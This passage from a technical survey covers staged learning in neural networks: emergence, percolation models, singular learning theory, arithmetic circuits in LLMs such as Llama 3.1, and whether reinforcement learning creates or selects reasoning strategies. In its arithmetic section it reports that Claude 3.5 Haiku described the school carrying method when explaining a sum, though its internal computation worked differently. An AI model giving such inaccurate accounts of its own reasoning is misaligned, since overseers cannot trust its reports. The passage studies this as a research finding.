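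The curves are sharper when more skills are involved, as Okawa and colleagues describe, but only relative to the wait before the rise. The rise from 10% to 90% takes longer with more skills, increasing from 219 steps for one skill to 296 for ten. Multiplication mainly adds a flat stretch at the start, which makes the rise look steep, especially on a logarithmic axis.

In their experiment, colour also developed much more slowly than shape and size. When two of the three probabilities are close to 1, the product of all three is close to the third. Multiplying them therefore explains why the model scored so low despite good shapes and sizes, but not why colour improved late and fast. Park and colleagues later found that models of this kind could draw unseen combinations from altered prompts before they could do so from ordinary ones, so the ability that developed late may have been responding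 to ordinary prompts.

The team repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour, and found partly the same order. One unseen combination appeared before some of the training combinations. They attribute this to an imbalance between women and men in the data.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) reaches a less dramatic conclusion about combinations of skills. It assumes that understanding a piece of text takes a random set of skills, and that the removable part of a model's loss closely tracks its mistakes on multiple-choice questions about the text. It then proves that when this part of the loss halves, the performance guarantee that held for single skills holds for pairs. Under typical scaling laws, that takes about a tenfold increase in scale, and another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to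 sets of four.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a model misapplies each skill 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets both skills right in 81% of pairs. Halving the error rate to 5% raises this to about 90%, the model's original accuracy on single skills. Arora and Goyal's proof is stronger because it holds wherever the mistakes fall, even if they are all on related texts.

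The result also implies real generalisation. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, far more than any training text can contain. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that its training text didn't show. But the theory assumes the scaling law and doesn't explain how a network combines skills, so it can't predict when a particular ability will appear. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

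### Percolation in an artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition of emergence than most, requiring a model to improve suddenly on several tasks at once when it learns a general regularity in the data. They invented a language so that they would know what those regularities were. It had a grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A man can walk, for example, but a telephone can't. They trained transformers to write valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences from given words, using new examples at every training step.

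Training had three periods:

- Within about 100 steps, the models began to write grammatical sentences.
- At around step 1,000, they went from almost no valid combinations of subject, verb and object to almost all valid. The loss dropped at the same point, and accuracy at unscrambling jumped soon afterwards.
- At around step 10,000, they began to match entities with the right descriptive properties more often. Accuracy had been barely above 10%, the level of choosing a class at random, and then climbed to 30–35%. The team calculates that memorised pairs could account for at most 20%.

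Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how connections spread through a material, offers a model of the third period. In this model, each entity and each property is a point, and a line joins any two that occur together in a sentence. If the training text describes a man as tall and stoic, and a lawyer as stoic, a chain of lines connects "lawyer" to "tall", and a language model could infer that lawyers can be tall. When there are few lines, the points form many small clusters. Once the number of lines passes a critical value, one cluster quickly grows to include a large share of the points, and many new inferences become possible.

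For E entities and K properties, the critical number of lines is about √(E·K), so with four times as many properties, the improvement should begin after twice as many steps. When the team varied the number of properties, they found this shift in both descriptive accuracy and the average probability of valid properties, a continuous metric. As expected, learning of grammar and subject–verb–object combinations did not shift, because neither depends on the number of descriptive properties.

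This result is impressive because few theories of emergence predict how far a jump will move. It confirms the predicted shift, but not where the jump occurs. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the formula gives about 4,000 pairs, and a model that reads a new batch of sentences at each step would pass that number well before step 10,000. Unscrambling of descriptive sentences followed a different rule. Its delay was proportional to K^1.5, so four times as many properties made the delay eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this.

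Percolation also predicts more of a bend in the curve than a jump, since the largest cluster grows continuously from zero. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) combines percolation with the idea that a task needs several skills. If the largest cluster contains a share g of all skills, the network succeeds at a task that needs m of them with probability of about g^m. For five skills, this probability rises from 8% to 59% as g goes from 0.6 to 0.9. Tasks that need skills of different difficulty have smoother curves, because each level of difficulty has its own transition.

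### When a complex solution becomes worth it

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a share of belief, and shifts these shares as examples arrive. After n examples, the total share that goes to the region around a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

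F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

L is the solution's average loss, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The weight on loss grows in proportion to n, while the weight on complexity grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. A simple solution with a slightly higher loss is therefore favored when n is small, but a more complex solution with a lower loss replaces it as n grows.

Suppose the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10. The two are equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples:

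| Examples | Benefit of lower loss | Cost of complexity | Belief in the complex solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80.0 | 89.9 | 0.005% |
| 9,100 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 99.96% |

The switch is sudden, although neither solution changes. Varma and colleagues explain grokking with a similar trade-off, in which the penalty depends on the size of the weights.

The formal definition of the learning coefficient λ uses the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. For a single weight w with loss w², the values with loss of at most ε run from −√ε to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For loss w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) therefore uses "simpler" to mean a smaller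 λ, not fewer parameters.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ at successive checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they randomly changed the weights while pulling them towards lower loss and back towards the starting point, and measured the average increase in loss. A small increase means that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, so λ is low. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes inside each stage.

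For a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model predicts each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common phrases of three or four tokens and begins to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant |

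The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's output changed measurably. The team also trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and later got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

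Researchers can compute λ without knowing the mechanism in advance, which they can't do with restricted loss and similar progress measures. But Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the match between stages and mechanisms is only a correlation. Their stages are also long (the fourth takes up half of all training up to the point where it ends), so a boundary in λ isn't evidence that anything changed suddenly.

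λ also fell in some stages, including the one in which previous-token heads developed. In the standard account of a transition, loss falls and λ rises. A lower λ at the same loss would reduce F too, so the formula permits such stages, but nobody has a full explanation of them. In the linear-rule model, many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero as λ fell, which may be part of the reason.

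### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

The most serious objection to singular learning theory is that nobody trains language models by Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner can move its belief to a distant region of weight space as soon as that region becomes better. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights in small steps, so it may reach that region long after the Bayesian learner would, or not at all. The n in the formula is also the number of examples, not updates.

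*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its connection to stages in ordinary training as a conjecture. Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues (2023) verified the Bayesian theory in tiny networks that compress and reconstruct their input. The formula predicted that Bayesian learning would switch between two solutions at 601 examples, and sampling found the switch at around 600. Gradient descent also jumped between solutions in these networks, with lower loss and higher λ after each jump.

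Several works partly answer the objection. *Math for AI safety* points out that one can derive gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows mathematically that gradient descent with added random noise drifts towards simpler solutions among those with equally low loss. The noise in ordinary training is different because it comes from the random choice of examples. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to connect the two by treating training as a form of diffusion. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies Bayesian methods only to the neighbourhood of each checkpoint. This makes λ a legitimate measurement of a network at one moment, but it doesn't explain why training moves to the next stage.

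### Where the theories disagree

The four theories simplify different things, and Zhao notes that one phenomenon can have several incompatible idealisations. They do make some different predictions:

| Theory | What determines which ability comes next | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | The strength of a pattern in the data | Smaller starting weights don't lengthen the plateau |
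| Quantization model | How often the text requires the skill | Rare skills regularly precede common ones |
| Composition and percolation | Whether the component skills or facts are in place | Teaching the components first doesn't bring the jump forward |
| Singular learning theory | The fall in loss compared with the rise in complexity | New mechanisms form with no change in λ |

Making a skill twice as common in the training data would do little to show which explanation is right, because the quantization model predicts half the wait and the other two predict about the same. In a deep linear network, doubling s from 1 to 2 moves the halfway point from 3.45τ to 1.90τ. In the Bayesian example, doubling the loss gap moves the switch from about 9,100 examples to about 4,200.

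Changing the starting weights is more informative. They affect how long a plateau lasts in a deep linear network, but they enter the Bayesian formula only through what the learner assumes in advance. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, the time to success depended mostly on the starting weights, which favours theories that follow the path of training. None of the four theories, in its simplest form, explains why some of Zhao and colleagues' networks settled permanently on a different rule from others with the same design and data.

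The theories also make different predictions about how complexity changes during training. Deep linear networks add one pattern after another and never become simpler. The falls in λ, and the shrinking weights during the cleanup period of grokking, are therefore evidence that the linear theory is incomplete.

In Lubana and colleagues' language, quadrupling the number of properties makes each pair of an entity and a property four times rarer. If each pair were a separate skill, the quantization model would predict a fourfold delay in learning. If the skill were instead knowledge of a whole class, its frequency wouldn't change, and the model would predict no delay. The observed delay was twofold, as percolation predicts, so on this task the connections between facts seem to matter more than the frequency of any one fact.

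Ordinary text allows a similar test when a common skill depends on a rare one. If frequency determines the order of learning, models should learn the common skill first, but if they have to learn a skill's components before the skill itself, the rare one will come first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which language models acquire skills, and that order is therefore evidence about why they learn in steps.

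## Do large language models do arithmetic with one algorithm or with many partial rules?

Small networks trained only on addition can learn a tidy procedure. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer transformer split long sums into parallel streams, one for each digit. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then trained a model whose whole addition algorithm they could verify, including the edge cases.

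Large language models learn addition as a minor part of learning to predict text. Many represent every whole number below 1,000 as one token, so they have to produce the answer to 226 + 68 in a single step, without writing down the units and carrying. One analysis of such models found a large collection of partial rules, while another found a single method based on trigonometry. Later work on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, suggests that the two analyses mostly describe the same computation at different levels, although neither explains carrying well.

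### Hundreds of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B. They patched activity from one prompt into another with a different answer to find which parts of the model affected the output. In Llama 3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

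Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, which the team calls a heuristic. One neuron, for example, activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raised the logit of the right answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 170. Other neurons responded to an even first number, a particular remainder, or two identical numbers. Their contributions added up, and the right answer usually got the largest total because it fit the most patterns.

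The team matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. They drew up the list of rules after looking at the neurons, so this figure partly reflects which patterns people find easy to recognise.

The ablations are better evidence. When the team removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. The damage was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer. For individual problems, the team then worked out from the numbers which rules should apply and removed the strongest neurons for those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

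The model's mistakes don't seem to come from having too few rules. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right.

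"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that a model's activity for a number *a* is close to a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sines and cosines place the number on four circles, and adding the straight line for *a* turns each circle into a helix. Position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit, and position on the period-2 circle shows whether the number is odd or even.

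To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced its activity for that number with the helix's approximation of its activity for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock, the algorithm that small networks use for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neuron layers 14–18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

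For 36 + 59, each circle favours candidate answers whose position is close to that of 95. If all four circles counted equally, the scores would be:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **4.00** |
| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
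| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The small circles distinguish 95 from its neighbours but not from 85 or 105, which have the same last digit, so the model needs the large circle and the straight part of the helix to get the size right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models.

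Waves in a model's representations are weak evidence alone. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports them in the input embeddings of many models, but Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that even a simple count of how often each number occurs in text has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger period-10 peak, yet a simple probe read the last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. The main evidence for the helix is therefore the patching.

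### Two paths to 95

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimates the size of a sum while another computes its last digit. The analysis replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of units that are easier to interpret but only approximately reproduce the model's activity.

For 36 + 59, the size path combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get a sum near 92. The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. The size estimate already includes the extra ten, so the model doesn't need a separate carrying step.

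Interventions mostly support this description. Suppressing the "ends in 6" unit changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough size of the numbers left the last-digit path largely intact. But suppressing the "ends in 9" unit gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic, so the description is incomplete.

The memorised table supplies intermediate results, which the model needs because a unit that becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers. The model also reuses these results elsewhere. For example, the unit for 6 + 9 is active when the model predicts times in astronomical tables and the publication years of journal articles.

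When a user asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, but the paths inside it don't work that way. The model can learn to explain addition from people's explanations and learn to do it by predicting answers. Ordinary training does little to make the two agree, so the model's explanation is poor evidence of the algorithm it uses.

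### The same computation at different levels

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the rules of individual neurons to the circles. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer, that do much of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer instead left it at 86%.

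These neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, which is the kind of rule that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But each neuron also pushes the model's activity in a particular direction on the circle for its own period, and the combined push of a group points to the right answer on that circle. Each group therefore carries out one part of a trigonometric calculation, even though its individual neurons look like partial rules.

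The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Patching activity from "6 + 8" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and patching in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle. Even when the model got the month wrong, patching often showed that its activity contained the correct sum.

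This reuse is evidence against the idea that the rules are an arbitrary patchwork. It also meets part of Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition of emergence, which requires compact internal representations that work across tasks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly reports that most rule neurons in three Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, keep their roles whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code.

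Baeumel and colleagues group the neurons by digit instead. They ran Llama 3-8B on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of its units-digit neurons with activity from 261 + 512 = 773. This should change only the last digit, giving 573. Interventions like this produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The success rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter version, while those in OLMo 2 7B were similar to the 8B model's. The team suggests that the rules of individual neurons may be fragments of these digit circuits. For instance, a neuron for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. But they examined only a small sample of neurons, and the circuits included so much of each layer that they are a much less specific description than a set of 28 neurons.

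These descriptions don't fit every model equally well. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared Llama 3.1-8B with Gemma 4-12B-it. It identified the parts of each model's activity that could change its numerical answers and measured how much of this effect came from directions close to the circles. Those directions recovered most of the effect in Llama but less than half in Gemma. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has units for sums that begin with particular digits, which circles describe poorly. The claim that partial rules and trigonometry are two views of one mechanism is therefore well supported for Llama 3.1-8B but much less certain for other models.

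### The trouble with carrying

Carrying seems to happen outside the digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues describe. When the team swapped in a units digit that should have carried 1 to the tens, the model mostly changed only the units digit of its answer. For example, replacing the units in 347 + 231 with those of 347 + 415 made 572 more likely than 582.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carrying in Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes its answers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The carry into a column is the whole-number part of

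Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. If those totals are 14 and 11, with nothing further to the right, Φ is 1.51 and the carry is 1.

The model's activity varied smoothly with Φ, as if it held an estimate of the carry that it then rounded down. Most errors were off by one in a digit, and they clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. The team attributes them to noise pushing the estimate across that whole number. Much of their evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the activity, so it doesn't prove that the model computes carries this way. But a method that compared two signals decoded from the activity could detect and correct many errors, which suggests that the right information was often present when the answer was wrong.

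On this account, gradual improvement in carrying can have a large effect on long sums. If the fractional part of Φ is evenly spread and errors are independent, reducing the typical noise from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the share of correct carries from 68% to 92%, and the chance of getting ten carries right from 2% to 44%.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that carries remain difficult even for frontier reasoning models. It also questions whether the addition circuits found so far are unique, or faithful to what the models do. This doubt applies most strongly to the digit circuits, because Baeumel and colleagues identified them from sums without carries. The experiments on the helix and the 28 neurons included sums with carries, but only of small numbers.

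A model may also change its method as sums get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a simple formula linked accuracy to the length of the numbers for Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The formula worked for all three models when the prompt made them follow a specified digit-by-digit procedure. This fits the idea that Gemini Pro normally uses different algorithms at different lengths, though the evidence comes only from its answers.

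### How partial rules can produce a jump

Rules that form one at a time can still make the score jump. Suppose a model solving 36 + 59 divides its probability evenly among the answers its rules allow. Sums of two whole numbers below 100 range from 0 to 198.

| Rules in place | Possible answers | Probability of 95 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 0.5% | 5.29 |
| The sum is in the nineties | 10 | 10% | 2.30 |
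| It is also odd | 5 | 20% | 1.61 |
| It is also a multiple of 5 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The last rule raises the probability of the right answer by 80 percentage points but lowers the loss only about half as much as the first rule did. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model learned to add when the last rule appeared. Whatever the order, the last of these three rules would account for at least half of the final probability. The answer here is a single token, so the jump doesn't come from requiring several tokens to be right, which is the usual exact-match explanation.

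Shared rules could also explain why accuracy improves on many questions together. A rule about odd and even sums helps with every addition problem, so strengthening it could make the right answer the highest-ranked one on many problems at about the same time. The model would improve earlier on problems where other rules already strongly support the right answer, so average accuracy would rise more gradually.

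Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the rules develop gradually in Pythia-6.9B, using checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final rule neurons already in place rose steadily. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would still be rule neurons at the end of training provided an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, which is good evidence that the model wasn't using another method earlier in this period.

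However, the model was already good at arithmetic at step 23,000, the first of these checkpoints. The experiment shows that the rules kept developing after the ability appeared, but not that they built up gradually beforehand. Testing that would require measuring individual rules and the log-probability of the right answers at earlier checkpoints. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic is even harder to explain, because it occurred between models of different sizes and OpenAI has not released their weights. Outside researchers can't check whether the 13-billion-parameter model lacked some of the rules or had weaker versions of all of them.

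## Does reinforcement learning create new algorithms or bring out old ones?

Language models acquire their partial rules for addition during pretraining, while they learn to predict text. Much recent progress comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This can raise scores after the pretraining loss has stopped falling. Researchers who have looked inside these models mostly find that existing parts have become stronger or that the model uses them at better moments. The best evidence for new procedures comes from controlled experiments that examine what models write.

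### Training on checkable answers

A base model is one that has only been through pretraining. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used method, then calculates each solution's advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

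The average and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.38. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A strategy therefore has to succeed occasionally by chance before this method can strengthen it.

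Researchers estimate what a model can do by chance with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard:

| | p, easy problems | p, hard problems | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
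| Before training | 0.40 | 0.005 | 20% | 52% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 40% | 50% | 70% |

Training doubles pass@1 here but lowers pass@1,000 by 30 points, because right answers to hard problems become ten times rarer.

Pass@k is a threshold metric, so it can also exaggerate a gain. If a solution has 20 steps and a model has an independent 0.5 probability of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and its pass@1,024 is 0.1%. Raising the probability for each step to 0.9 brings pass@16 to 87%. The ability would look new, although the model had only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

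### Evidence that training selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

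A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the team read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The team also found that the base model gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model could already have produced them. This last test is weak because it covered only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens. If five decisive tokens in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of 0.01 instead of nearly 1, the perplexity would rise by only 2%, but the solution would be ten billion times less probable.

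Coverage does not always shrink. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that in a smaller model, pass@1 rose from 0.580 to 0.613 and pass@256 rose from 0.945 to 0.969.

Training with random rewards gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning brings out abilities already in the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes reinforcement learning started from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2. The training hardly helped at early checkpoints. At later ones, rewarding correct answers raised scores on invented school maths problems, and at still later ones, random rewards did too. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve the problems. The point in pretraining at which reinforcement learning began to help depended on the task. After 462 billion tokens,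 rewarding correct answers brought accuracy to 97.5% on a lookup task but only 8.5% on the maths problems.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of models and intervened inside the base model of each pair. The other model in each pair was a reasoning model, which writes out long solutions before answering. Their method had three steps:

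1. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences by internal activity into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activity.
3. They let the base model write solutions. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

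For the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this steering recovered about 76% of the gain over the base model on three maths tests, though it affected only about 5–12% of tokens. It raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on school maths problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Random vectors made the base models worse. The steering recovered only 11% of the gain for four distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

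Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. Their interventions are good evidence that many of these behaviours were available in the base models. But the reasoning model helped throughout, and deciding when to backtrack may itself require a new mechanism. Steering also recovered only about half of the gain on the two harder tests for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models.

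*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a case between creating a new algorithm and bringing out an old one. A vector computed from a base model's activity made the reasoning model finetuned from it backtrack, but did not have this effect on the base model itself. The base model had a relevant representation but no working behaviour that used it, unlike the image models, which could already draw small blue circles.

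### Evidence for new abilities

Longer training may do more than select among strategies the base model already has. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, an experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025). The training expanded what a model could solve on letter puzzles where the base model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* adds that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a new strategy arose.

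Their own benchmark, DELTA, therefore uses separate families of artificial programming problems. The main family comes from Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

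Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt succeeded. Researchers then rewarded programs for each test case they passed, and later switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. Fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 steps after the switch, but the share then jumped to nearly 100%. The same partial-credit training failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems. In a task about simulating bouncing balls, a trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost none that needed a qualitatively different solution.

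Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking, but the Manufactoria model was also failing its training problems during the plateau, unlike models that grok modular addition. A long plateau would be expected even if training only amplified a rare strategy. Let p be the probability that a model uses the only strategy that works. Under GRPO, the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), grow on average at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is tiny when p is small. If p starts at one in 10,000, it stays below 1% for about 82% of the time it takes to reach 99%. The jump is therefore only weak evidence that a new algorithm formed at that moment, although it is strong evidence of a large practical gain.

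Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied how models combine skills. Each skill was predicting what a function does to a string. A function might reverse the string, for example, or repeat its last letter. A model first learned the single functions by next-token training. Reinforcement learning on combinations then taught it to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer chains, while next-token training on the same data did not. The skill of combining also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's single skills. Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where they already do well when given many attempts.

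Later experiments disagree about whether knowing the single skills is enough:

- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports the idea. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.93% on unfamiliar combinations after learning single skills and then practising combinations by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning directly on combined examples gave 10.46%.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no improvement on chains of calculations unless fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.
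- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports under 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions after reinforcement learning alone. A warm-up on combined examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

The starting model's chance of combining skills correctly may explain the difference, since GRPO can't learn from attempts that all fail.

### Shortcuts that the training data did not contain

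In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The model first learned to rewrite strings with single rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take too many tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

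Since the team knew every rule, they could check each written step. The model first got better at applying single rules. From about iteration 5,000, it increasingly combined several rules into one step, replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of first changing "ae" to "c" and then "bc" to "a". These shortcuts overtook single-rule steps at about iteration 12,500. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so it did not directly reward valid shortcuts.

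Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. A solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and fine-tuning then copies that step. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, where bad steps are more common, so it discourages those steps. Models rarely developed shortcuts unless their pretraining text contained runs of consecutive reductions, even when the total number of reductions was about the same.

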